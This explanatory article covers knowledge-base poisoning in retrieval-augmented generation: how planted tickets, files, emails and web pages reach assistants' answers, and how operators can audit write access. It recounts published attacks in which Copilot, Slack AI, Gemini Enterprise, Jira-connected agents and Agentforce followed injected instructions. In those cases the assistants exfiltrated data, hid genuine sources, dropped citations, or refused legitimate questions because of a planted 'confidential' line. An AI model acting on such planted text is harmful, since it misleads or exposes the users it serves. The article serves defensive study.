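# Knowledge-base poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation: how planted documents become trusted answers, and how to test for, prevent and repair it

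## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what it means to poison it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions in which software first fetches relevant passages from a document store, then gives them to a language model along with the question. Without those passages, the model can draw only on its training data, which would not include the returns policy a shop adopted last month. Retraining the model after every policy change would be far too expensive. With RAG, the shop adds the policy to its *knowledge base*, all the documents the system can search, and the next answer can reflect it.

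*Knowledge-base poisoning* means changing a RAG system's answers by planting documents in its knowledge base, without touching the model. Anyone who can get text into the knowledge base can do this. Suppose a retailer's support assistant correctly tells customers that they have 30 days to ask for a refund. Someone opens a support ticket that mentions a 90-day refund period as if it were the policy. The retailer's software copies closed tickets into the knowledge base every night, so from the morning after the ticket closes, the assistant may tell other customers that they have 90 days.

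### One refund question, from source to answer

The retailer's knowledge base draws on the official returns policy, help-centre articles and closed tickets. Mixtures like this are common. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an open-source support chatbot that reads official documentation and the company blog. The chatbot also reads GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads, which members of the public write.

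*Ingestion* turns a raw document into searchable entries. Software extracts the plain text from a web page, a PDF or a ticket export, then splits it into *passages* (also called chunks), each of which the system stores and retrieves as one unit. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the method. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool makes passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and overlaps neighbouring passages by 400 tokens. Splitting can separate a passage from the heading that marked it as a customer's message, leaving only the sentence about 90 days.

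An embedding model then converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The embeddings go into a *vector store* (or index), a database that later returns the entries nearest to a question. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* describes an index that also maps each passage to its original document so that the system can cite it.

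Now a customer asks how long she has to return a jacket for a refund. The embedding model turns her question into numbers as well, and the *retriever*, the component that scores passages against a question, returns the passages with the highest scores. Real systems add more steps. OpenAI's tool rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, and searches by keyword as well as by meaning. Ask Astro uses a language model to reword the question in two ways. A *reranker*, a second and slower model, then reorders the retrieved passages, and in Ask Astro a language model removes any that look irrelevant. All of these steps select for relevance, and a ticket about the refund period is highly relevant to her question.

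Finally, the software combines the remaining passages, the question and standing instructions on how to answer into one prompt. The model writes that the customer can return her jacket within 90 days, and the interface adds a link to the source.

### The similarity score and the top-k rule

Write *q* for the question, *d* for a passage and *f* for the embedding model. The retriever gives each passage the score

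s(q, d) = sim(f(q), f(d))

where sim measures how close two embeddings lie. One common choice is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Another is cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. (Some retrievers, including the one that Lewis and colleagues used, have one encoder for questions and another for passages. The rule stays the same.) If D is the set of all stored passages, the retriever returns

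Rₖ(q) = { d ∈ D : fewer than k passages in D have a higher score than d }

or, ties aside, the *k* passages that score highest: the *top k*. The number is small. AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation* gives a default of up to five results, and OpenAI's tool puts at most 20 passages in front of the model unless the developer changes the setting.

Suppose the retailer's system uses k = 3, and that before the attack the best scores for the jacket question are 0.84 for the returns policy, 0.79 for an article on exchanges and 0.71 for one on delivery times. The planted ticket, which is almost entirely about refund periods, scores 0.86, so it ranks first and the delivery article drops out. The model then receives both the false refund period and the true one. The ticket only had to score above 0.71 to be retrieved, and ten million other passages about shoes and gift cards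 would not have made that harder.

The formula has no term for truth, authorship or age. Operators can account for age separately. AWS, for example, lets them filter on metadata such as the date a document was last changed. For the refund question, preferring recent documents would backfire because the ticket is newer than the policy.

### How it differs from poisoned training data and from prompt injection

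Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to rewrite a RAG system's memory by editing its documents, and they tested how closely its answers follow the documents. They listed 82 world leaders whose offices had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date, and asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each office. The model got 70% of the 2016 leaders right with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The experiment shows how heavily answers of this kind depend on the indexed documents, but not how few documents it takes to change an answer, because the researchers swapped the entire index.

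A *planted document* is one that somebody puts into the knowledge base to change the answers other people get, and a *target question* is one whose answer that person wants to change. Intent is part of the definition, so a forgotten help-centre article about a Christmas promotion with a 90-day refund period is not a planted document, even though it would produce the same wrong answer and the customer could not tell the difference.

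Training-data poisoning alters the material a model learns from and so changes its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, whereas knowledge-base poisoning leaves the weights unchanged. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) made this distinction for retrievers in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, makes it for language models, where the attacker needs no access to the weights. The author of a support ticket has little chance of reaching the training data of the retailer's model, but the ticket takes effect as soon as the software indexes it. The attack also takes little effort, as Trail of Bits point out, because many RAG applications search collections far smaller than the datasets used to train models. But it can be easier to repair, since an operator who finds the ticket can delete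 it, while a poisoned model may need retraining.

The boundary is not strict. Embedding models are also trained, so someone who poisons an embedding model's training data can bias which documents the system retrieves. And if the retailer later trains a model on its own support transcripts, the 90-day answer can pass from the knowledge base into that model's weights.

*Indirect prompt injection* means hiding instructions to the model in content that it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. A ticket that tells the model to disregard the returns policy is an injection, but one that only says the refund period is 90 days contains no instruction. *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls such content "declarative misinformation". Injected instructions can do more kinds of damage because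 they may get a model to leak a user's data or call other software, whereas a false fact does harm only when someone relies on it. The false fact is probably harder to spot, though. Earlier studies cited in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors for injected instructions can have high hit rates and few false alarms, but an ordinary sentence about refunds contains no instruction for them to detect.

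One document can contain both a false fact and an instruction, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists poisoning and instruction-carrying documents as separate threats. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a planted document that contains commands as poisoning, because the attacker acts on the document store first. Support material is even harder to classify because genuine internal guidance contains many sentences that both state a policy and give an order, such as "Agents should approve refunds up to 90 days after purchase."

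### Why the wrong answer looks right

The prompt presents whatever the retriever found as evidence. In the documentation for LlamaIndex, a framework for building RAG systems, *Completion Prompts Customization* shows a default prompt that tells the model it is an expert system "trusted around the world" and must answer from the provided context, not from prior knowledge. AWS recommends that developers tell its Nova models, in capital letters, not to use any information outside the reference texts. Such rules are useful because models sometimes make things up when they answer from memory. But the AWS advice applies to reference text from a trusted source, and an index full of customers' tickets is not a trusted source.

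What a model learned in training could in principle contradict a false passage, but it often won't include one retailer's refund period. In that case only the real policy can contradict the passage, and only if it also made the top k. The default LlamaIndex prompt removes another safeguard by instructing the model never to refer directly to the context it was given. LlamaIndex's *Chat Prompts Customization* shows that this rule also excludes openings such as "Based on the context". A model that follows the rule will not write "according to a customer's ticket", which would have warned the reader.

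Passages from very different sources can also look alike inside the prompt. Trail of Bits found that Ask Astro treated community discussions as "no less authoritative than official documentation". Ask Astro also ran documents together as unstructured text, with no robust way to tell where one ended and the next began, so a commenter could imitate the layout of a GitHub thread and forge its authors' names, including official ones. (The project has since fixed the forgery problem.) Such a prompt lacks reliable *provenance*, the record of who wrote a passage, which channel it came through and who approved it. It also lacks a *trust level*, a label on each passage that shows how far anyone has reviewed its source.

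The answer also includes a citation. AWS describes citations as a way to refer back to the original data source and check accuracy, and they work that way for an employee who opens the link and recognises a customer's ticket. To the customer with the jacket, a link to a document on the retailer's own system looks like a statement from the retailer. The ticket exists and does say 90 days, but the citation doesn't show whether anyone at the company ever read it. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a confident tone and cited sources could lead people to rely too much on such answers, but they did not measure this effect on users.

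### A short history

Lewis and colleagues ran their 2020 system on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They noted that no external source is likely to be entirely factual, but they did not consider hostile authors. Attacks came once products began to read material that strangers could write. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues used planted instructions to steer applications including Bing's GPT-4 chat. That October, Zhong and colleagues attacked the retriever. They optimised 50 passages on one set of search questions, then added them to other collections. On a financial dataset, at least one of the passages appeared in the top 20 results for over 94% of questions. That result was for the most vulnerable retriever they tested, and the passages read unnaturally. Zou and colleagues later observed that such passages can be retrieved but cannot make a language model repeat a chosen falsehood.

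*PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues first circulated in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, targeted the answer itself. *Architecture Matters* (2026) calls it the first systematic attack of its kind. The literature then grew quickly. *Architecture Matters* cites a 2025 benchmark that tests 13 attacks against 7 defences, and Xu and colleagues found 552 eligible works on RAG security up to April 2026, though this count is rough because a language model did the screening. The terminology is not yet standard. "Corpus poisoning", "knowledge corruption" and "knowledge poisoning" all refer to attacks on the document store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classes these attacks as "data poisoning", a term that Zhong and colleagues reserve for attacks on training data.

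## Where outsiders can write into a knowledge base

The security consultant Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, describes security teams that spend hours checking users' questions but approve the document pipeline without scrutiny because "that's all internal data". At the retailer, customers wrote most of this internal data.

An outsider here is anyone the operator has not chosen as an author, such as a customer, forum member, supplier or job applicant. Whether an outsider's text can end up in an answer to a customer depends on who can write to a source, who checks the text before the software indexes it, how soon a search can find it, and whose questions can retrieve it. These conditions vary considerably between sources and often depend on a single setting.

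### Support tickets

Anyone with an email address can usually open a support ticket, and in some products that ticket can become part of the knowledge base. ClearFeed, a helpdesk product, lets companies add past tickets as a knowledge source, which its AI agents use to answer new questions. An administrator chooses "All Requests" or "Specific Channels", and a "Duration" setting controls how far back the first indexing goes. Tickets from public channels can be used to answer other customers, while private tickets are used only in answers for support staff. The set-up instructions include no step for checking whether the tickets' claims are true.

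When tickets give conflicting answers, ClearFeed's agent gives priority to the more recent one so that its answers reflect policy changes. This also gives a newly planted ticket priority over older tickets that contradict it.

Microsoft offers a connector that copies Zendesk tickets into the index behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. By default, it picks up changes every 15 minutes and recrawls everything once a day. The most important setting is "Access permissions". Its default, "Only people with access to this data source", limits a planted ticket to employees who could already open it in Zendesk, but in a support department those are the people who answer customers. "Everyone" puts tickets into all users' search results. For its similar ServiceNow connector, Microsoft warns administrators not to choose "Everyone" outside an isolated test, because that option ignores permissions.

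The ServiceNow connector now takes in both active and inactive tickets by default, according to itelio's *Ticket status updates more frequently in ServiceNow Tickets Copilot connector*, a copy of a Microsoft notice. This means it may take in tickets that nobody has read yet. Taking in only closed tickets would still be a weak safeguard, because support agents close a ticket when the customer's problem is settled or the customer stops replying, and neither shows that the customer's statements were correct.

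Other vendors don't use tickets to answer customers directly. Pylon's *Can AI Agents use historical issues in responses?* says that they can't, "by design", because past issues may contain one customer's private information. This rule also keeps planted tickets out of the agents' responses, but they could still get in through Pylon's internal tools, which can use past issues and include one that drafts articles. Help Scout's *AI Drafts* also learns from previous conversations, but it only drafts replies, which a member of staff reviews before sending.

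### Help articles drafted from tickets

Drafting tools do not search tickets directly. They distil tickets into help articles, which makes an outsider's job harder and the result more convincing.

Zendesk can generate a help centre of up to 40 articles from as many as 50,000 solved or closed tickets per brand. The tickets must have come in by web form or email, the two channels most open to strangers. The software summarises the tickets, groups them by common problem and saves the articles as drafts for staff to review. One odd ticket among 50,000 would probably not show up in the articles.

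Intercom, which sells a helpdesk with an AI agent called Fin, has different requirements. Sher's *Use AI-powered Suggestions to improve Fin* explains that the feature compares Fin's failed answers with successful human replies, ignores conversations in which no employee responded, and waits until there are enough conversations on a topic. Gleap, a smaller vendor, examines each conversation when its ticket closes and looks for "the general fact behind it", but also only if a person answered. A customer's claim should therefore not reach the knowledge base unless an employee says something that supports it.

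Employees can introduce misleading information into a knowledge base unintentionally. Suppose an agent at the retailer lets one customer return a coat after 80 days as a goodwill gesture. A tool that extracts general facts from support conversations may conclude that the shop accepts late returns. My AskAI's *What is Historical Ticket Training?*, a vendor's blog post, warns about this kind of material in old tickets, including "one-off promises". Someone who wanted to change the answer could deliberately try to obtain such a promise.

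What enters the knowledge base then depends on the reviewer. At Intercom, a teammate with the permission "Can create and manage content in Knowledge" accepts or rejects each suggestion and can open the conversations behind it. Accepted snippets (short pieces of text that Fin can draw on) become available to Fin immediately. The workload can be heavy. For companies that run Fin on top of Zendesk or Salesforce, Fin's *Content from conversations* describes a switch that syncs the ticket or case history, processes up to 20,000 conversations from the previous month and produces as many as 200 snippets for review. Intercom also checks for contradictory content every Sunday, but Fin could use a 90-day snippet accepted on a Monday to answer customers all week before the check runs.

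Some vendors have let companies skip the review. In 2024 Intercom let companies either hold snippets as "pending" or make them available immediately, and it recommended making them available immediately. Microsoft's *Manage Customer Knowledge Management Agent* describes software that turns cases, conversations, emails and notes into articles. A preview version had a setting called "Automatically publish compliant articles as soon as they're created", and administrators could choose between an internal audience and one that included external portals. The standard compliance checks listed in Microsoft's *Update knowledge base using customer knowledge management agent* remove sensitive data and duplicates but don't test whether an article is true, though companies can add their own checks. With automatic publishing on and external portals included, a claim could go from a support case to a public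 page before any employee had read the article.

These tools mostly draft articles on topics the knowledge base doesn't cover. Microsoft's agent compares each case with the existing knowledge base to decide whether the case needs a new article. The retailer already has a page on its 30-day refund period, so a tool is less likely to draft an article about refunds than one about, say, returning a gift without a receipt, which the official pages don't cover.

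### Uploaded files, shared drives and mailboxes

Outsiders' files often enter a knowledge base through an employee. For example, a supplier emails a price list, the buyer opens it, sees nothing wrong and saves it to a shared folder, and the folder's next sync adds it to the index. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists email attachments, shared drives and online template collections as ordinary routes for a crafted file. The buyer checked only what appeared on screen, which can differ from the text extracted for the index. That text can reach everyone who shares the folder, or anyone who can query the index if it ignores the folder's permissions.

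Small differences between products change how outsiders can add text to an index. Microsoft's Zendesk ticket connector does not index attachments, so a customer can get a claim into that index by typing it in a message but not by attaching a PDF. Another product may index both messages and attachments.

Anyone can write to a published email address, and the only check is usually a spam filter. If an assistant searches one employee's inbox, anyone who emails her can influence the answers she gets, and if it searches a shared mailbox for returns, a sender can influence the whole team's answers. Posting in workplace chat requires an account, but the messages have a wider reach than people may expect. Schneider points out that in Slack, every member of the workspace can search messages in a public channel, including those who never joined it.

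### Wikis, forums and scraped web pages

Outsiders may be able to edit an internal wiki even if it requires a company account, because contractors may have accounts too. Many wikis also publish an edit as soon as it is saved. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists enterprise wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material among the sources that an operator may not fully control.

Attackers don't need an account with the operator if the knowledge base includes pages from the open web. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes attackers who post their text on Wikipedia, social media or a public forum and wait for a crawler to collect it. If the assistant serves the public, anyone's question may retrieve that text. Outsiders can also get text in through the retailer's own website if it shows product reviews and the scraper copies the whole page.

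A crawler may copy a forum or wiki post before moderators review it. Trail of Bits describes *front-running*, in which someone who knows the ingestion schedule posts a discussion just before the crawler runs and deletes it straight afterwards, so the forum's moderators never see it. Ask Astro, the support chatbot that the firm audited, had no process for removing deleted posts from its vector store, so the planted text would have stayed there. Its only protection against inaccurate community content was to skip Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower.

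In *split-view poisoning*, somebody changes a web page after the operator has inspected it and approved it as a source. Approving an address therefore means trusting everyone who can edit the page later, including a future owner of the domain.

### An assistant's own memory

Some assistants save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts from earlier work. An outsider usually cannot edit these notes but can put a false claim in a web page, email or ticket that the assistant reads, stores and later retrieves. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia said that a false fact may come back weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". He also said that mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique so far.

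Because the software writes the note itself, the note may be saved without anyone approving it. It can affect the next session. If each user has a separate memory, only that user's questions are exposed, but if a support assistant keeps one memory for all its customers, every customer's questions are exposed. Deleting the ticket would not delete the note.

### What ingestion loses

A person reading the original ticket would see a customer's name, an email address and a conversation, but much of this can be lost before the model reads the passage. By default, Microsoft's Zendesk connector does keep each ticket's requester, submitter and channel (the "ViaChannel" property), though an administrator can remove these properties. They also describe the ticket as a whole, so they do not show whether the customer or the employee wrote a particular passage.

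Labels can also make a passage look more official than it is. Copilot's citations show a display name that administrators choose for the connector, and Microsoft says this name "signifies trusted content". Every ticket gets that name, whoever wrote it. A customer may not even get a link to the source. According to Intercom's *How to use Snippets with Fin*, an answer based on a snippet came with only a message that the company had provided public and private sources.

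Text extraction also removes formatting, so hidden text becomes ordinary text. Li tested ten widely used programs that extract text from Office files. He placed unique marker strings in many parts of Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents and checked which ones appeared in each program's output. In 19 places, at least one program extracted text that a person would not see in the normal view, such as hidden paragraphs, hidden rows or text positioned outside a slide. In another 12, at least one program dropped text that a person would see. Every program had at least one mismatch.

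Dropped text can also cause problems for the retailer even without an attacker. Some popular Word extractors skip headers, footers and footnotes, so an official policy could lose the footnote that excludes sale items, and an old version could lose the header that marks it as withdrawn.

Screening out every file with hidden content could block many legitimate files. In a sample of 2,229 real files from government and open-data sites, Li found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations, though files that customers send to a shop may differ. He also uploaded a Word document containing a hidden false claim to eight chat assistants and coding agents. Five adopted the claim in all ten trials, one adopted it in two, and two never did. Because the assistants received the file directly, these tests show that hidden text can get through extraction and be adopted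 in answers, but they don't measure how often a search would find it.

PDFs and web pages can both give a model text that differs from what a reader sees. Earlier studies cited in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) found that HTML comments that don't appear on the displayed page can still reach the model, and that altered fonts can make the extracted characters differ from the ones on screen. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 imitation social-media pages that carried instructions in places such as hidden sections, image descriptions and invisible characters. Without defences, models followed the planted instructions for 34% of questions when these were in hidden sections, and for about 25% on average across all hiding places. Stripping out hidden markup roughly halved the average.

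The researchers chose those hiding places because they commonly survive ingestion, but they did not measure how many commercial pipelines keep text hidden there. They also counted how often a system obeyed instructions, not how often it repeated false claims. A ticket with a false refund period can state it in visible text, which even a cleaning step that works perfectly will keep.

Finally, ingestion puts everything in one place. In Happy Plugins' *Set Up AI Draft Answers*, a single settings tab for a Help Scout plugin has switches for resolved conversations, published documentation, the company's website and external websites, with an "Index All" button below. Clicking it puts the customer's claim and the official policy in the same index.

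### An inventory of write access

An operator can find out how exposed the index is in an afternoon or two, without attacking anything:

1. List every source from the settings of the live system, since architecture diagrams go out of date. Give each channel its own line: a ticket's text and its attachments may follow different routes. Include drafted articles and the assistant's memory.
2. For each line, write down who can add or change text without an employee approving that text. Trace drafted articles back to the conversations behind them.
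3. Note how long new text takes to become searchable, and whether deleting the original also removes the copy.
4. Note whose questions search the source, and which filters apply.
5. Count the passages from each source.
6. Check the answers by sending a harmless marker, such as an invented product name, through each channel. Search for it, and look at which author details came with it.
7. List the questions for which a wrong answer would be costly, and name the source that ought to answer each one.

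The marker test is worth running because documentation can be inconsistent. Zendesk's help page on generating articles gives a window of 30 days of tickets, but Zendesk's blog gives 90 days for what appears to be the same feature.

The invented retailer's knowledge base holds 200,000 passages. Its inventory looks like this:

| Source | Passages | Share | Who can write | Check before indexing | Searchable |
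|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed policy pages, including help articles | 1,000 | 0.5% | Two employees | A manager approves each change | The next morning |
| Resolved tickets | 149,000 | 74.5% | Any customer, by web form or email, and support staff | None | The morning after the ticket closes |
| Public forum | 50,000 | 25% | Anyone who registers | None (moderators remove spam later) | Within a week |

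All three sources share one index, the search doesn't filter by source, and any customer can ask the assistant anything. Outsiders can therefore write to sources that supply 199,000 of the 200,000 passages (99.5%).

They did not write all of those passages, because tickets also contain replies from staff. If staff wrote half of the ticket passages and outsiders wrote everything on the forum, outsiders would account for 124,500 passages, or about 62%. The retailer cannot work out the true figure if ingestion dropped the authors' names. The higher number is still better for planning, because it covers the places where the next planted document could go.

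A single ticket is enough to cause a wrong answer if it ranks in the top three, so neither percentage is the chance of a wrong answer. Deleting 100,000 old tickets would reduce the share only to 99%, and a new ticket could still enter that night.

The list of questions is more useful. When a customer asks how long she has to return a jacket, the answer should come only from the policy pages, but tickets and forum posts compete with them. If she asks whether she can return a gift without a receipt, which the policy pages don't cover, the assistant can draw only on sources open to outsiders, and no official passage will contradict a false claim. For a question about getting a stain out of suede, the forum is the right source because she wants other customers' experience.

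The retailer can therefore keep its tickets and its forum. If the system searched only the 1,000 reviewed passages for refund questions, the share of text open to outsiders in those searches would fall from 99.5% to zero, and the system would still answer the suede question from the forum.

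## Documented cases in products and on the open web

Security researchers have planted text in several widely used workplace assistants and changed the answers other people received. They mostly planted instructions to steal data, whereas the retailer's attacker plants a false refund period. Both attacks begin in much the same way, with somebody who has little or no authority writing something that the assistant reads while working for somebody else.

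### A false sales report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The published case closest to the planted refund ticket is a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined what a dishonest employee could do to Copilot with a shared document. The attacker needs permission to save a file on the company's SharePoint drive and share it with colleagues, which employees ordinarily have.

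In their example, a regional manager at an invented company writes a report that shows jacket revenue rising in three regions. A saleswoman who wants to damage the business saves a second report with a similar title. In it, she lists much lower revenue, changes the increases to decreases and writes that the company is shutting down its sales operations in those regions. The sales director then asks Copilot how jacket sales are going.

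With only the false figures in the planted report, Copilot described both documents, named both authors and linked to both files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the director would notice the contradiction and start asking questions. (The answer printed in the paper is messier than that. It combines the real report's revenue with the fake report's falls, and the paper doesn't explain whether Copilot mixed them up or somebody made a copying mistake.)

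That result is mildly reassuring for the retailer. If its assistant told the customer that one document says 30 days and another says 90, she would at least know to check. But the result comes from one illustrative conversation, and it depended mostly on Copilot naming each document and its author. An assistant whose prompt forbids it to mention its sources, as LlamaIndex's default prompt does, might give only one of the two figures.

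Once the researchers added a sentence to the fake report claiming that it took precedence over all other documents, Copilot answered from the fake report alone and never mentioned the real one. The sentence had the same effect at the start, in the middle or at the end. A further instruction made Copilot leave out the citation as well, so the director could no longer see who had written the report.

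In another variant, the fake report included a line marking it as confidential. Copilot then refused to discuss jacket sales, even though the genuine report was still there and the director was allowed to read it. A planted ticket could similarly stop a shop's assistant from answering refund questions, which would be a nuisance even if nobody read a false number.

The researchers also timed the attacks by repeatedly asking Copilot the same question until the answer changed. With one planted document and 100 genuine documents on the topic, the version that hid the real report took 74 seconds to work. With 50 planted documents and 500 genuine ones, it took nearly seven minutes. These times measure how quickly Copilot picked up new files in 2024, not how often such an attack would work across different questions.

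#### How long the effect lasted after deletion

Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* reported that the attack "can persist even after the malicious content is removed". This is true, but the effect was brief in the paper's tests. Copilot kept using the planted document for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted it. When they kept the file and removed only the false text, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. In a related test with genuine documents, Copilot could still reveal deleted information for roughly three minutes.

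During that interval Copilot still showed a link to the deleted report, but the link was dead. The director would have had a false answer with an official-looking source that he couldn't open. An attacker who deletes the file at the right moment removes the most obvious evidence.

A false answer can last much longer if somebody reuses it. If the director pastes Copilot's answer into a strategy memo and saves the memo to the shared drive, Copilot can later retrieve it. The memo has a respectable author and contains no suspicious instruction, and it remains on the drive after the saleswoman's report is deleted. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain and say their experiments showed that two of the attacks could be combined. They did not measure how often employees in a real company would copy a false answer into a new document.

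The 42-second figure also covers only Copilot's own indexing. The retailer copies tickets once a night, so a deleted ticket could stay searchable until the next run. In a system like Ask Astro, which had no process for removing deleted posts, it could stay searchable indefinitely.

The paper doesn't report a response from Microsoft. SPARK Lab, the University of Texas group behind the work, says the problem also affects RAG systems built on other models, and blames "improper setup of access control and data security mechanisms". That only partly explains the jacket example, because the saleswoman was allowed to share her file. The paper itself also attributes the problem to the lack of separation between data and instructions.

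### A message in a channel that nobody else had joined

Slack AI answers questions from a company's chat messages. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security firm PromptArmor in August 2024, shows how a member of a workspace could use Slack AI to reach a colleague's private messages.

The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts one message in it. Colleagues would find the channel only by searching for it, but Slack AI searches every public channel. In the demonstration, the victim had saved an API key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) in a private channel. When she asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both her private message and the attacker's public one.

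The attacker's message instructed the model to display a fake error with a link to log in again, and to put the key inside the link. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker, who had no access to the private channel and didn't need to know what the key was. PromptArmor also planted a message that led Slack AI to give a phishing link to people who asked for a summary of their manager's messages.

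Slack AI's citations were unreliable. In the API key demonstration, it cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In the phishing demonstration, it cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called this behaviour "fairly stochastic". An operator who investigates a bad answer by following its citation could therefore find a legitimate document instead of the planted one.

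PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels they haven't joined was "intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read the message, but it didn't address what the message could make the assistant do. On 20 August, PromptArmor published its report and Slack deployed a patch.

Slack (2024) said in its security notice that the attack required an existing account in the workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances". It also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The cybersecurity news site SC Media noted that Slack did not directly confirm that this was the flaw PromptArmor had found, although the dates match.

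On 14 August, Slack AI also began using uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor thought that an outsider without an account could probably get instructions in through a PDF that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack. The firm had finished testing before the change and hadn't tried this. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about such files and got no answer.

### Emails and invitations from outside

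EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025, let an attacker steal a company's data by emailing an employee, without needing an account at the company. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the email could mention ordinary subjects such as employee onboarding or leave of absence. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, Copilot found the email and followed its instructions to collect information from the employee's earlier chats and send it to the attacker's server.

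An attacker who plants a refund ticket or a document about employee leave is guessing that people will ask about that subject. Plenty of customers and employees eventually will, so the attacker can write the text and wait.

The email also got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and the filters that remove links and images. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page says that the attack could have exposed anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any company files that Copilot had fetched.

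Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and companies can also configure Copilot to ignore external emails. The title of a later case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was in real use, although the exploit was a demonstration.

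A similar flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. Noma Security found it in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a shared Google document, a calendar event or an email. Administrators at each company choose which sources Gemini may search, and every employee's question can then draw on them.

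An employee's routine search could then retrieve the planted item. Gemini treated its contents as instructions, searched the other data the employee could access for sensitive terms, and put the results into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the results to the attacker. SC Media reported that Noma showed this in a video. The published accounts describe a proof of concept and name no victim.

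Google worked with Noma on a fix and changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows as Gemini Enterprise.

PromptArmor and Aim both sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, so they have a reason to make each flaw sound serious. But Slack, Microsoft and Google all changed their products after the reports, which suggests the problems were real.

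### Tickets and forms that an agent opened directly

Support tickets have also carried attacks. In the best-known demonstrations, an employee asked an AI agent to work on a ticket, and the agent opened it directly instead of retrieving it from a searchable index. The attacker's text therefore reached the model without having to resemble anyone's question or rank well in a search.

In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's software for handling support requests. Atlassian had recently released a connection based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use other software. In the attack, an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket through the MCP connection, the tool carries out the instructions with the employee's permissions.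 It may copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or alter data in the company's system.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* also describes the attack as a proof of concept. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, found it familiar and called it a classic example of the "lethal trifecta". This is his term for an AI system that can read private data, is exposed to strangers' text and can send information out.

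In August 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published a variation that targeted a programmer. Snyk (2025), another security company, explains that a malicious Jira support ticket could take control of Cursor, an AI coding agent, when it was connected to Jira through MCP. Such agents may have access to passwords and other credentials, so a customer support ticket could cause damage in the engineering department. Here too the agent seems to have fetched the ticket from Jira itself.

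Web forms are even more open than ticket systems. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves each submission as a sales lead in its customer database. Noma Security found that a stranger could get Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to carry out instructions by putting them in the form's description field. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma disclosed the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled.

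The planted text did nothing until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, the agent then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, looking up information about other leads and sending it out through an image request, much as Gemini did. This sequence suggests that the agent read the record directly rather than finding it by searching for similar text.

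Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. These changes block the route by which data left the company, but they wouldn't stop a support assistant from giving customers false information, such as a wrong refund period, because that doesn't require sending anything to an attacker's server.

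A ticket that an agent opens directly also affects only the employee handling it, whereas one retrieved from a shared index can affect everyone who asks a similar question. The Jira and Salesforce cases show that agents will act on a stranger's text, but not how often a search would find it.

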